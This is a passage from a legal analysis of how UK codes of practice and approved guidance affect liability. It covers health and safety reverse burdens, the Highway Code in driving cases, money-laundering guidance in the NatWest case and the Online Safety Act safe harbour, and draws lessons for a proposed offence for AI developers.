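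British courts have applied this test with varying results. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man convicted of possessing cocaine with intent to supply argued that he had not known what was in his bag. The maximum sentence was life imprisonment, and most of the judges in the House of Lords thought the statute should place only an evidential burden on such a defendant.

Two years later, in *R v Johnstone* (2003), the House of Lords accepted a legal burden on traders accused of selling counterfeit goods, who had to prove that they reasonably believed they were not infringing a trade mark. Lord Nicholls first set out the scale of counterfeiting, including its estimated cost to the British economy of £9 billion a year. Traders also know that counterfeits are a risk and are best placed to explain what they believed. The offence carried up to ten years in prison, so the prospect of a long sentence does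 not automatically rule out a legal burden.

In *Sheldrake v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004), the House of Lords reached different results on two offences. It let a legal burden stand for a driver found drunk in charge of a car, who had to prove that he was not likely to drive it, but reduced the burden to an evidential one for a man accused of belonging to a terrorist organisation. Lord Bingham thought that the question could not be settled by "any rule of thumb", so courts have to look at each provision and how it works in practice. Lord Hope repeated the remark in *Chargot*, and the blog post *Don't mention rights* (2008) quotes it.

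The leading decision on section 40 is *R v Davies* (2002). Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing JCB digger crushed one of his subcontractors to death. He argued that section 40 should impose only an evidential burden. The Court of Appeal accepted that the section limited the presumption of innocence, because a jury could convict him without being sure that he could reasonably have done more. But it held that this limit was justified, necessary and proportionate.

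The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v AH Ltd* (2021) gives the reasons for shifting the burden of proof to the defendant. The Act exists to protect people's safety, and those with duties under it have chosen to run a business in a regulated field. The prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the safety standard was breached. According to the judgment in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, this requirement "is not a formality", because the cause of an accident may be unknown or open to debate. The defendant then has to prove facts it already knows, and it can do so in any way it likes.

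The court also worried that if the defendant only had to raise the issue, the trial would focus on what the regulator thought should have been done, when Parliament had meant it to focus on what the defendant did or should have done. It thought the prosecution might also struggle in the most complicated and serious cases, where only the defendant had the relevant expertise. Slabe makes a similar argument for requiring AI developers to prove that they took reasonable precautions.

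In *Davies*, the court found the burden proportionate partly because defendants did not face prison. An Act of 2008 then introduced sentences of up to two years for individuals. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope considered the change and decided that the burden was still proportionate given the legislation's purpose.

The defendants in *AH Ltd* tried to reopen the question. A nursing home resident had died in 2015 from burns after scalding water entered her bath, and the company and a director both faced charges. Their lawyers made several arguments:

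- Reasonable practicability is part of the offence and not a separate defence, so the prosecution should prove it.
- The distinction between "regulatory" and "truly criminal" offences is arbitrary.
- HSE has ample powers to investigate, and both sides already call experts on what was practicable.
- The prosecution has to prove dangerous driving even though road accidents injured more than 160,000 people in 2018, so the scale of a danger does not justify a reverse burden.

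The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. It found nothing disproportionate in section 40, but it relied mainly on the Lords' approval of *Davies*, which bound it, and did not answer each argument in turn. The argument from road deaths seems the strongest of the four, because it shows that Parliament can regulate a very dangerous activity without a reverse burden. However, road accidents usually happen in public, while the evidence about a factory's safety decisions is mostly inside the company.

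None of these rulings was about section 17, and the reasoning in *Davies* only partly supports it. An employer can read the code in advance and knows what alternative measures it took, so it should be able to prove them. But section 17 goes further than section 40 by letting a court treat as proved something that the prosecution would otherwise have to prove. Section 40 covers a question on which the employer bears the burden from the start. The equivalence route is therefore important to the fairness of section 17, because without it an employer that had found a safer method than the code's could be guilty merely for departing from the text.

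### Corporate manslaughter

A code has a weaker effect when an organisation is charged with corporate manslaughter, because the organisation does not have to prove that it took reasonable care. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, the prosecution must prove that the way the organisation managed or organised its activities caused a death and amounted to a gross breach of a duty of care, meaning one that falls far below what could reasonably be expected. It must also prove that senior managers played a substantial part in the breach.

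Section 8 of the 2007 Act guides the jury on whether a breach was gross. Jurors must consider whether the organisation failed to comply with health and safety legislation and, if so, how serious the failure was and how much of a risk of death it posed. They may also consider relevant health and safety guidance, which the Act defines to include any code, manual or similar publication from a body that enforces health and safety law. Ordinary HSE guidance, such as its advice on lifting and carrying, therefore has the same standing under section 8 as an approved code. An industry association's own code falls outside the definition, but jurors can still consider it because section 8 lets them take other relevant matters into account.

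Suppose that a worker at the factory with the cooling tower dies of Legionnaires' disease, and the company, which departed from L8, is charged both over its risk assessment and with manslaughter. On the risk assessment charge, the jury must take the company's failure to meet its duty as proved unless the company shows that it met the duty in another way. On the manslaughter charge, the jury may give the departure from L8 whatever weight it thinks right, and it must acquit unless it is sure that the breach was gross.

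## What does a breach of the Highway Code prove in a driving prosecution?

In a driving prosecution, a breach of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in England, Scotland and Wales, is evidence against the driver but does not shift any burden of proof. Courts treat the Code much as a corporate manslaughter jury treats a health and safety code. By contrast, a breach of an approved code under section 17 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does shift a burden of proof.

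### How ministers revise the Code

Ministers first issued the Code under an Act of 1930. Section 38 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* keeps it in force and sets the procedure for changing it. The Secretary of State must consult representative organisations of their choice, lay the proposed changes before both Houses of Parliament and wait forty days, not counting long adjournments. If either House votes against the changes in that time, the Secretary of State cannot make them but may propose a different version. Parliament therefore has a veto that it lacks over HSE's approved codes, although the Highway Code has the weaker effect in court.

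The largest recent revision went through this procedure. The government laid *Alteration to the Highway Code* before both Houses on 1 December 2021, and the official list of changes, *Updates* (2025), dates the new text's publication to 29 January 2022. The revision introduced a hierarchy of road users, in which those who can do the most harm bear the most responsibility, and advised drivers to give way to pedestrians waiting to cross at a junction.

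The minister does not have to go to Parliament to update the Code when the update merely reflects a change in the law. This appears to be true of a 2023 update, made when the speed limit in built-up areas of Wales fell from 30 to 20 mph.

### Rules that restate the law and rules that advise

Many rules in *The Highway Code* restate legal requirements. They use the words "MUST" or "MUST NOT" and cite the legislation behind them, so breaking one is an offence. The remaining rules are advice, worded with phrases such as "should" or "do not". A single rule can contain both. Under rule H2, drivers must give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and should give way to one who is waiting to cross. Failing to give way to the pedestrian on the crossing is itself an offence, while failing to give way to the one waiting matters in a prosecution only if it helps to prove another offence.

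Under section 38(7), failing to observe any provision of the Highway Code, whether mandatory or advisory, does not in itself make a person liable to criminal proceedings. But any party to civil or criminal proceedings may rely on the failure as "tending to establish or negative any liability which is in question".

"Negative" is a verb here, meaning to disprove. A breach of the Code can help to disprove liability when someone other than the defendant committed it. For example, a driver accused of careless driving after hitting a cyclist at night could rely on the fact that the cyclist had no lights, contrary to the Code.

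The subsection deals only with failures. It does not mention what a court should make of a driver who observed every rule.

### Careless and dangerous driving

Courts judge the two main offences of bad driving against an imaginary "competent and careful driver" (Ormerod and Laird, 2021, *Selected road traffic offences*). Driving is careless if it falls below the standard expected of that driver. It is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would have been obvious to that driver. The danger must be of injury or of serious damage to property. Careless driving carries a fine and penalty points, while dangerous driving can lead to two years in prison even if nobody is hurt.

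Neither definition mentions the Highway Code, but the courts use it as evidence of how a competent and careful driver behaves. In *R v Taylor* (2004), the Court of Appeal called it a guide to the standard expected of such a driver. Ormerod and Laird, citing the same case, add that not every breach will be enough to establish dangerous driving.

Suppose a driver turns left into a side road without giving way to a woman waiting to cross, and the police charge him with careless driving. The prosecutor can cite rule H2 of the Highway Code as evidence that a competent and careful driver would have waited. The driver might reply that a van was close behind him and that stopping suddenly would have been riskier. He does not have to prove this. If there is some evidence for it and the magistrates are left unsure whether a careful driver would have stopped, they must acquit him. On a charge of dangerous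 driving, the same breach would help the prosecution much less, because the prosecution would also have to prove that the driving fell far below the standard and that the danger was obvious.

The standard is the same for everyone, regardless of a learner's inexperience or, the Court of Appeal has held, a police driver's advanced skill. But the jury or magistrates decide what the standard requires in each case. Lord Woolf, then the Lord Chief Justice, said "It is the jury who should set the standard," in a passage quoted in a 2006 judgment published by The National Archives.

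This leaves room for inconsistency. Ormerod and Laird think that whether a driver is convicted of dangerous or only careless driving depends partly on chance, because people disagree about what counts as "far below" the expected standard and appeal courts rarely interfere. In 1999 a jury acquitted a motorist of dangerous driving at 145 mph, more than twice the speed limit, although the driver had undoubtedly broken a mandatory rule. The apparent reasons were the quality of the car, the driver's ability and the state of the road. The later ruling on police drivers would probably now prevent a jury from counting ability in a driver's favour, but a jury could still find that a serious breach of the Code was not dangerous driving.

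### *R v Holder* and the missing helmet

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Kai Nathanial Holder v R* (2023), usually known as *R v Holder*, shows how a jury can use a breach of the Highway Code. On an August evening in 2019, Kai Holder, who was 17, rode a stolen scooter along a residential road in Feltham, west London, with a 14-year-old friend, Bradlee Alboni, on the back. Neither wore a helmet. The speed limit was 20 mph, and both sides agreed that the scooter was travelling at 37 to 44 mph. Holder looked back over his shoulder while one of the boys spoke to two young men on the pavement. The scooter drifted into the kerb and overturned, and Bradlee died of head and spinal injuries.

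Holder accepted that he had driven carelessly and caused the death. He offered to plead guilty to causing death by careless driving, but the prosecution refused and pursued the charge of causing death by dangerous driving. The jury therefore had to decide whether his driving fell far below the standard and whether the danger was obvious.

The prosecution wanted to rely on the missing helmet. Rule 83 of the Code requires riders and pillion passengers to wear one, restating a duty in the 1988 Act and in regulations made in 1998. A rider who carries a passenger under 16 without a helmet commits an offence. The defence argued that the helmet could affect the sentence but was irrelevant to the standard of driving, since it made no difference to how Holder handled the scooter. It also argued that riding without a helmet could not in itself be bad driving, because the law exempts Sikhs wearing turbans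 from the requirement.

The trial judge let the jury consider the helmet, and the jury convicted. She did exclude the fact that Holder had no licence. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. In its view the exemption balanced public safety against religious freedom and did not settle the question, and the jury could use the missing helmet in two ways:

- To judge how far the driving fell below the standard. A competent and careful driver who knew that his young passenger had no helmet would not have ridden at twice the speed limit while looking backwards.
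- To judge whether the danger was obvious. The risk of injury to an unprotected passenger was much greater and easier to see.

But the court also said that the jury could not have convicted Holder of dangerous driving on the missing helmet alone. Under the Act, a person drives dangerously if, and only if, certain conditions are met, and in a case like this they concern the way he drives. The missing helmet was one of the circumstances in which Holder drove, and it made his speed and inattention more dangerous. A boy riding carefully at 20 mph with a passenger without a helmet would have broken rule 83, and the criminal law behind it, without driving dangerously.

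Under the ruling, conduct that breaches the Code can still be enough to convict. Some breaches consist of the driving itself, such as following much too close to the vehicle in front, which prosecutors list as a possible example of dangerous driving. A jury could convict on that conduct alone if it was sure that the conduct met both parts of the statutory test. The Code's rule would help the jury decide what a competent driver does, but the conviction would rest on the test in the Act.

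*Holder* shows more about the limits of what a breach proves than about the Code's own influence. Legislation requires helmets, so the jury could have heard about the requirement even if rule 83 had never existed. An advisory rule depends much more on the Code, and civil courts have said the most about how much weight such a rule carries.

### Why civil courts refuse to presume negligence

Section 38(7) applies to claims for damages as well as to prosecutions. A claimant only has to prove negligence on the balance of probabilities, so one might expect a breach to be enough by itself in a damages claim, if it is enough anywhere.

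In *Powell v Phillips* (1972), a car struck a woman from behind as she walked home at night. She wore dark clothes and had her back to the traffic, and she had been stepping into the road at times because the pavement was covered in slush. The driver argued that she was partly to blame. Lord Justice Stephenson assumed that she had broken the Code's rules for pedestrians, but he judged her by what common sense required, not by what a perfect pedestrian would have done. He found that she was not negligent and that the driver was entirely responsible. The court held that a breach of the Code creates no presumption of negligence and is only one of the circumstances on which a party can rely.

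In *Brown v Paterson* (2010), a motorcyclist without indicators turned right at night across the path of a car that was passing him near a junction. He relied on Highway Code rules against overtaking when in doubt or where drivers might come into conflict with others, for example near a junction. The Court of Appeal found no breach, because nothing had suggested that he was about to turn. It also repeated that a breach would not have established negligence by itself or created a presumption of it.

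*Goad v Butcher* (2011) concerned a motorcyclist who hit a tractor and trailer that was turning right. Townsend and Standing (2021), in *RTAs and Vulnerable Road Users*, quote Lord Justice Moore-Bick's view that whether a breach is even evidence of negligence depends heavily on the circumstances and on who is claiming. That suggests a rule meant to protect one group of road users may carry little weight when someone else relies on it. The headline of Insurance Post's *Law report* on the decision described the breach as irrelevant. Townsend and Standing, both barristers, call a breach "prima facie evidence of negligence", meaning evidence that would be enough if nobody rebutted it. Under the reasoning in *Powell* and *Brown*, that description is too strong.

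A breach can still decide a case, depending on the facts. In *Burton v Evitt* (2011), a driver turning right into a pub car park had slowed down, signalled and checked his wing mirror twice. A large car behind him blocked his view, and a motorcyclist overtaking the queue at 45 to 50 mph crashed into him. Under rules 179 and 180, he should have checked his mirrors and blind spot again before turning. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that he should have inched out until he could see, and found him negligent, but it cut his share of the blame from one third to 20%.

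### What the Code can and cannot promise

This approach is fair to a driver with a good reason for departing from the usual rule. A seven-year-old girl waiting at the kerb near a primary school ran into the side of a turning lorry, which ran over her. Her lawyers relied on the 2022 advice to give way to pedestrians waiting at a junction. Keoghs' *Context is everything* (2024), by the solicitors who defended the claim, reports that the judge did not read the rule as requiring drivers to stop every time. Stopping would have carried its own risks, because a lorry driver moving off again has blind spots and many pedestrians were about. In a prosecution under a rule like section 17, the driver would have had to prove that carrying on was as safe as stopping.

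The accident happened before the new wording took effect, but the claimant could still argue that the wording reflected what careful drivers already did. Section 17 does not allow this argument, because it applies only to a code in force at the time. If a code is treated as a guide, its date matters less. This helps when practice changes quickly, but later advice may then count against someone who could not have read it.

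This flexibility also avoids the problem of reverse burdens. A breach of the Code cannot lead to the conviction of a driver whose guilt the jury doubts, because the prosecution must still prove its whole case.

Following the Code does not guarantee that a driver will be found blameless. A driver can cite compliance as evidence of careful driving, and it will often be good evidence, but section 38(7) gives it no particular weight. *Give the Code Some Teeth* (*Commercial Motor*, 1957) drew attention to this lack of protection after *White v Broadbent*, and called for the Code to have more force. In that case the Court of Appeal had shown that a lorry driver who signalled to the vehicle behind that it could overtake, in supposed obedience to the Code, might still be held to blame for what followed. Drivers also cannot always tell whether they have complied. The argument in *Burton* was partly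 about what "blind spot" meant, and in *Brown* it was about how much doubt should stop someone overtaking.

The Highway Code's rules may settle little when the facts are uncertain. In *Maina Kumari Rai v Advantage Insurance Company Limited* (2026), a car turning right at night struck a pedestrian in dark clothing. The High Court considered the rules on watching for pedestrians at junctions relevant, but the pedestrian's claim failed because she had not proved that a reasonably careful driver would have seen her in time.

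This uncertainty is tolerable for drivers partly because courts understand driving. Ormerod and Laird note that expert evidence is rarely necessary, since jurors are well able to judge whether someone drove badly. Few jurors could judge the security of an AI developer's test environment, so they would probably rely more on a code, or on whichever expert persuaded them. Under the offence Slabe proposes, the developer, unlike a driver, would also bear the burden of proof on its precautions. A provision copied from section 38(7) would let prosecutors use the developer's departures from a code against it, but would not mention its compliance.

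## What does Treasury-approved guidance do in money-laundering prosecutions?

In a money-laundering prosecution, a court deciding whether someone committed an offence must consider whether that person followed the approved guidance. The law does not specify what the court should conclude if they did or if they did not. The rule on the Highway Code, by contrast, deals only with people who break the Code.

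Money laundering is, broadly, dealing with the proceeds of crime, often to disguise where they came from. Banks, lawyers and accountants are well placed to notice it, so Parliament made it a crime for them not to report it.

### The offence of failing to report

Section 330 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* applies to people working in the "regulated sector", which means businesses such as banks that carry out activities listed in the Act. A person commits the offence if four conditions hold:

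1. They know or suspect that someone else is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting it.
2. The relevant information came to them in the course of regulated business.
3. They can identify the launderer or locate the laundered property, or they believe, or ought reasonably to believe, that the information may help to do so.
4. They do not report it as soon as practicable to the National Crime Agency or to their firm's nominated officer, the person the firm appoints to receive such reports.

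Section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* creates a matching offence for nominated officers. If a colleague's report leads the officer to know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or gives reasonable grounds to do so, the officer must pass the information to the National Crime Agency.

Because "reasonable grounds" are enough, an honest employee who never suspected anything can be guilty. The government's explanatory notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* call this a "negligence test". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A person with a reasonable excuse for not reporting commits no offence. Section 330 also protects lawyers who received the information in legally privileged circumstances, and employees who suspected nothing and had not received the required training from their employer.

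For almost two decades, prosecutors seldom used section 330 on its own. The Law Society's *Prosecution of 'failure to disclose' offences* traces their caution to a 2002 comment by Lord Goldsmith, then attorney general, that the measure would apply only where someone had planned or carried out laundering. Osborne Clarke's *Revised CPS guidance on prosecuting the section 330 failure to disclose offence* (2021) reports that the Crown Prosecution Service dropped that condition in June 2021. The law firm Kingsley Napley objected in *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021) that this effectively removed a significant element of the offence. A trial without proof of laundering would depend mainly on whether the facts should have made the defendant suspicious, and official guidance is most useful on that question.

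### What the court must do with the guidance

Under section 330(8), the court "must consider" whether the defendant followed any relevant guidance in place at the time. The guidance must come from a supervisory authority or another "appropriate body", and the Treasury must have approved both the text and the way the body published it. An appropriate body is any body that regulates or represents a trade, profession, business or employment, so a trade association qualifies. Section 331(7) applies the same rule to nominated officers.

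Suppose a café owner starts paying far more cash into a bank than a café is likely to earn. The cashier suspects nothing and makes no report, and the money turns out to come from drug dealing. Suppose also that approved guidance advises staff to ask about such deposits and record the answer.

If the cashier asked, and the customer gave a plausible account of a new catering contract, the jury must take into account that the cashier followed the guidance, which is good evidence that she had no reasonable grounds for suspicion. The jury could still convict if it was sure that something else, such as the customer's obvious panic, should have alerted her. If she ignored the guidance, the jury must take that into account too, but it can convict only if it is sure that reasonable grounds existed. Under a rule like section 17 of the health and safety Act, her departure from the guidance could have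 proved that they existed unless she showed otherwise.

The guidance therefore shifts no burden of proof. The Cabinet Office, as the first section explained, sees little practical difference between this kind of rule and the one for the Highway Code. But two differences could matter to a defendant. First, a court has to consider the guidance even if neither side relies on it, so a judge would presumably have to mention it to the jury. Second, the statute covers people who followed the guidance as well as people who did not, so a defendant who complied can point to an Act that makes their compliance relevant, which a careful driver or employer cannot do.

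Section 21A of the *Terrorism Act 2000* creates a parallel offence of failing to report suspected terrorist funding. Its guidance rule, in subsection (6), is the same as the one in section 330. The offence is slightly wider. The version in force since October 2013, which Better Regulation's *Failure to disclose* (2013) reproduces, has one fewer condition than section 330's four, because the information does not have to help identify anyone.

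### Who writes the guidance and what the Treasury approves

The industry has written guidance on money laundering since 1990, twelve years before section 330. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), which operated under the auspices of the British Bankers' Association when Parliament passed the Act, writes the guidance for the financial sector. According to the explanatory notes, industry bodies draft the guidance and decide whether to ask for Treasury approval, which the notes call an "additional safeguard". The phrase suggests that ministers saw approval as a protection for firms.

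Other professions have followed the same model:

- JMLSG's *Prevention of money laundering/combating terrorist financing* (2017) covers the UK financial sector. JMLSG's own board approved that edition.
- The Legal Sector Affinity Group (LSAG) writes guidance for lawyers, including a part for barristers and advocates.
- CCAB's *AML Guidance for the Accountancy Profession* (2022) covers accountants, and has a separate appendix, with Treasury approval, for those who handle insolvencies.

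Under section 330, the Treasury approves both the content of the guidance and its method of publication, but the section sets a test only for the method. The method must be appropriate, in the Treasury's opinion, to bring the guidance to the attention of the people it is likely to affect. The section does not require the Treasury to consult anyone, give reasons, put the text before Parliament or check that the recommended methods catch launderers. By contrast, HSE must at least consult before it approves a safety code.

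Approval therefore shows that a government department found the text acceptable, but it is weak evidence that a firm following the text will detect laundering. This matters more here than in health and safety, because the people who write the guidance represent those whose conduct a court will judge by it. The guidance's weaker legal effect partly compensates for this, since a court need not acquit someone just because they followed a lenient code.

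Guidance also has no special status in court until the Treasury approves it. According to one version of the barristers' guidance, LSAG had submitted it to the Treasury and courts would have to consider it "once approved". Until then a court could treat it only as ordinary evidence, although a regulator might already ask a barrister to justify departing from it.

### Regulation 86 and the due diligence defence

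Sections 330 and 331 punish individuals who do not report. Separately, *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds Regulations 2017* (2017) require firms to keep systems that make laundering easier to spot, for example by checking customers' identities and monitoring their activity. Breaching one of these rules is an offence under regulation 86, with a maximum of two years in prison for an individual. Unlike the United States crime of wilfully failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, the offence does not require wilfulness.

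Regulation 86 has its own guidance rule, which differs in two details. The court "must decide" whether the defendant followed the guidance, so it has to make a finding rather than just bear the guidance in mind. Guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main regulator of banks, counts without Treasury approval, while guidance from other supervisors and from industry bodies still needs it. The 2017 Regulations originally also required courts to decide whether the defendant had followed certain European guidelines, but the government removed that requirement at the end of 2020, when the UK's transition out of the EU ended.

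The regulation also gives a defence to anyone who "took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence" to avoid committing the offence. LSAG reads the guidance rule as applying to this defence as well as to the breach, which seems right because a court cannot decide whether someone committed the offence without ruling on the defence.

Regulation 86 is thus close to what Slabe's AI offence would need. It puts a defence of reasonable steps and due diligence in the same provision as a duty to look at a code, whereas the bribery and fraud Acts have a defence but do not require courts to consider the official guidance. Three features would limit what the code could settle in an AI case:

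- **The breach.** Under regulation 86, the prosecution must first prove that the firm broke a specific requirement. Slabe's offence has no such step, so far more would depend on the defence.
- **The word "all".** A firm could follow every line of its guidance and still have missed a reasonable step that the guidance did not mention. This wording makes it harder for any code to be a complete answer.
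- **The burden of proof.** Regulation 86 does not state who has to prove the defence. Regulation 88, on a different offence, expressly requires the defendant "to prove" a reasonable belief. A defendant could argue from the contrast that regulation 86 imposes only an evidential burden, but English courts sometimes infer a legal burden from a statute that does not spell one out. An AI statute should leave no doubt on the point.

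### NatWest and the Bradford gold dealer

The FCA's prosecution of National Westminster Bank (NatWest) led to the first criminal conviction of a bank under the money-laundering regulations. The case was brought under the 2007 regulations, which came before the current ones. According to the barristers' chambers 2BR, the 2007 regulations also had a due diligence defence and required courts to take guidance into account.

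The customer was Fowler Oldfield, a company in Bradford that bought and sold gold. NatWest at first turned it down as too risky, then accepted it in 2011 on the understanding that turnover would be about £15 million a year and that the bank would handle none of its cash. Over about five years the company deposited about £365 million, of which about £264 million was cash. It deposited up to £1.8 million in cash a day.

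Mrs Justice Cockerill (2021), in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*, listed what had gone wrong:

- In December 2013, a bulk review of customer records changed the company's risk rating from high to low. The bank could never say for certain why.
- The automated monitoring system read cash that arrived through the bank's cash centres as cheques, which attracted weaker checks. Staff sometimes switched the cheque rules off, for example because they produced too many alerts.
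- The system had no specific rules for high-risk customers until March 2016, although the accountancy firm KPMG had pointed out the gap in 2011.
- The managers responsible for the account did not properly test the customer's explanation for the sudden arrival of large amounts of cash.

According to the FCA's *NatWest fined £264.8 million for anti-money laundering failures*, some employees reported Scottish banknotes turning up in branches across England, musty-smelling notes, and people behaving suspiciously as they paid money in, but the staff who received these reports took no appropriate action.

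NatWest pleaded guilty in October 2021 to three offences of inadequate monitoring. In December the judge fined it about £264.8 million, a third less than the £397.2 million she would have imposed without the plea. According to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2021), she wanted a sentence that management and shareholders would feel. The bank also had to pay about £460,000 in confiscation and just under £4.3 million towards the FCA's costs.

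The JMLSG guidance counted both for and against NatWest. The judge noted that whether a firm has committed an offence depends partly on whether it followed the guidance, and she accepted that the overall design of the bank's monitoring was in line with it. But the bank's policy required closer automated monitoring of riskier customers only "where the capability to do so exists". Under the guidance, firms were expected to check that transactions fitted each customer's risk profile, with no such exception.

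She also identified a risk that the JMLSG guidance had missed. Staff could rely too heavily on a customer's relationship manager when judging suspicious activity. NatWest's policies did not address this, although the FCA's *Financial Crime Guide* had warned about it. Under regulation 86, a court would now also have to consider relevant FCA guidance, which reduces the danger of relying on a document that the industry wrote for itself.

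Most of the failures, however, were in how the bank ran its systems. A written policy that matched the guidance did not help when the software mistook cash for cheques. The same could happen to an AI developer whose written safety policy fully followed a code but whose monitoring tools did not work.

### Professional criticism and the 2026 reforms

The NatWest case is weaker authority on guidance than its size suggests. The bank pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide how far a well-designed system would have supported a due diligence defence. The judge sentenced on facts agreed by the bank and the FCA, so her comments about the guidance did not follow a contested argument.

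Banks commonly divide their controls into three "lines of defence": the staff and systems that deal with customers, a central compliance function and internal audit. The agreed statement of facts in the NatWest case blamed only the first. In *NatWest's leaky defence and the importance of the agreed statement of facts*, the law firm Howard Kennedy found it odd that nobody explained why in any detail. The firm thought the statement had played a vital role in determining, and perhaps limiting, how blameworthy the bank appeared.

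The government has recently revised the 2017 Regulations without changing what guidance does in court. In a 2025 policy note on a draft of the changes, HM Treasury recorded a commitment to improve sector-specific guidance. The government concluded that the core framework was broadly fit for purpose, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The Law Society had called in June 2024 for any reforms to avoid disproportionate burdens, according to its *Money Laundering Regulations review*.

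The final version, *S.I. 2026/621* (2026), is dated 9 June 2026, and most of it took effect three weeks later. It converts thresholds from euros to pounds, tightens the rules for cryptoasset firms and narrows one description of the transactions firms must look out for from "complex" to "unusually complex". It does not change regulation 86. In February 2026, section 330 gained an exception for suspicions that arise only from certain checks on benefit claimants, but the duty to consider guidance did not change.

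## What protection does a technology firm get from following an Online Safety Act code?

If a technology firm follows a code under the Online Safety Act 2023, the law treats it as having met the duty that the code covers. Employers, drivers and banks do not get this protection from following their codes. The Act became law in October 2023. It covers search engines, such as Google, and services where people share content, such as social media, forums and dating apps (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing). Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes the codes and enforces the Act.

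The Online Safety Act's structure resembles the one the Robens committee recommended for workplaces. The Act puts broad duties on firms, such as taking proportionate steps to protect users from illegal content, and the codes describe practical ways to meet them.

### How sections 49 and 50 work

Under section 49 of the Online Safety Act, a provider of a regulated user-to-user or search service that takes the measures a code recommends for a duty counts as complying with that duty. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* calls this a "safe harbour".

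Section 50 sets out the other effects of a code:

- Failing to follow a code does not in itself make a provider liable to legal proceedings.
- A code is admissible in evidence.
- A court or tribunal must take a relevant provision of a code into account if the provision was in force at the time in question.
- Ofcom must do the same when it investigates and enforces.

For a firm that departs from a code, this is much like the rule on Treasury-approved guidance, and no burden of proof shifts.

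The safe harbour covers a firm only if it takes every measure relevant to its service and to the duty in question. If a dating app takes all the measures on illegal content except one about moderation, it loses the automatic protection for that duty, although it may still comply in another way.

Section 49's protection also covers only the duties it lists, which do not include the duty to assess risks. Many measures apply only to services with a medium or high risk of a particular harm. A firm that wrongly rated itself as low risk could not use the code to excuse its poor assessment, and it might have skipped measures that applied to it.

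Section 49 also gives no protection outside the Act. If a victim sued the firm for negligence, or prosecutors charged it with an offence under another statute, the court would merely take the code into account.

A firm may take "alternative measures" instead of those in the code. It must then pay particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy, and Ofcom must consider whether the alternatives extend across all areas of the service and include suitable safeguards. The firm must also record the measures it took and explain how they meet the duty.

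The technology department's 2026 *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, written for Parliament, says providers may use alternatives if they "can demonstrate equivalent compliance". That sounds like the equivalence route in section 17 of the health and safety Act, but section 49 of the Online Safety Act only specifies what Ofcom has to consider, not who has to prove what. In practice, a firm without good records would struggle to persuade Ofcom, whoever has to prove compliance.

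### How Ofcom makes a code

Ofcom must first consult many groups, including representatives of providers, users, children and victims; experts on human rights and technology; and the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection. It then sends a draft code to the Secretary of State.

The minister can order changes only on limited grounds, such as national security, public safety or an international obligation, and cannot require Ofcom to include a particular measure. The minister must normally publish the order and the reasons for it.

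The draft then goes to Parliament, where either House can veto it within 40 days, as with the Highway Code. If neither does, Ofcom must issue the code, which takes effect 21 days later. If the minister ordered changes, both Houses may have to approve the draft, depending on the reason for the order. Ofcom can make minor amendments without consultation or parliamentary scrutiny if the minister agrees.

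Ofcom's codes receive more scrutiny than HSE's codes or the Treasury's guidance. This is justified because Ofcom must accept that a firm following its code has met its duty, so a lenient Ofcom code, unlike a lenient HSE one, prevents enforcement.

Schedule 4 to the Act requires a code's measures to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what they involve in practice, and proportionate to the risk that each kind and size of service presents.

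The first codes on illegal content, one for services where users share content and one for search engines, came into force in March 2025. The children's codes followed that July. HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025) gives 25 July as the date for search services. Under section 51, most of the duties began only when the first code on them came into force, so firms could read an official description of how to comply before they had to.

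Parts of the system are not yet in place. In July 2026 Ofcom published draft codes on fraudulent advertising, which will apply to the largest services, according to LexBlog's *UK online safety update* (2026). Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027.

### An example: blocking known intimate images

In 2026 Ofcom added a measure against sharing intimate images without the subject's consent. It recommends "hash matching", in which software turns an image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abusive images. A platform can then block repeat uploads of the same picture without anyone checking every upload or the victim reporting each copy.

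DSIT explains that the measure applies to services where users can share images and the risk of this abuse is medium or high. It covers some small services, such as high-risk file-sharing sites, and large general search engines whatever their risk level. About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the proposal. Some worried that databases might contain fingerprints of images that nobody had checked, so platforms could block pictures that were not abusive. Ofcom responded in part with draft guidance on how much of the detected content humans should review.

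Suppose a file-sharing site is at high risk of hosting abusive images. If it installs hash matching as the code describes and takes the other measures that apply to it, it counts as having met its duty on illegal content. This remains true even if someone uploads an abusive image that is not in any database and the image spreads before anyone reports it.

The site might instead use its own AI classifier, which holds any upload that looks intimate until the uploader shows that the subject agreed. This might catch new images that hash matching would miss, but the site would have to record how the classifier meets the duty. Ofcom would look at whether the classifier covered the whole service and protected lawful pictures and users' privacy. If it found the classifier inadequate, Ofcom could fine the site.

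Ofcom accepts that some providers will choose the safe harbour to avoid this risk. The code therefore strongly influences providers, even though departing from it does not in itself break the law. Ofcom (2026) warned firms that September that they had only weeks left to put the measures in place. It used similar language about its next set of changes. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) tells sites that they "must" introduce measures that are recommendations under the Act.

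### Where criminal liability comes in

Ofcom investigates breaches of the safety duties and can fine a firm up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Latham & Watkins, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*). A breach does not in itself lead to a criminal trial. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom 2026).

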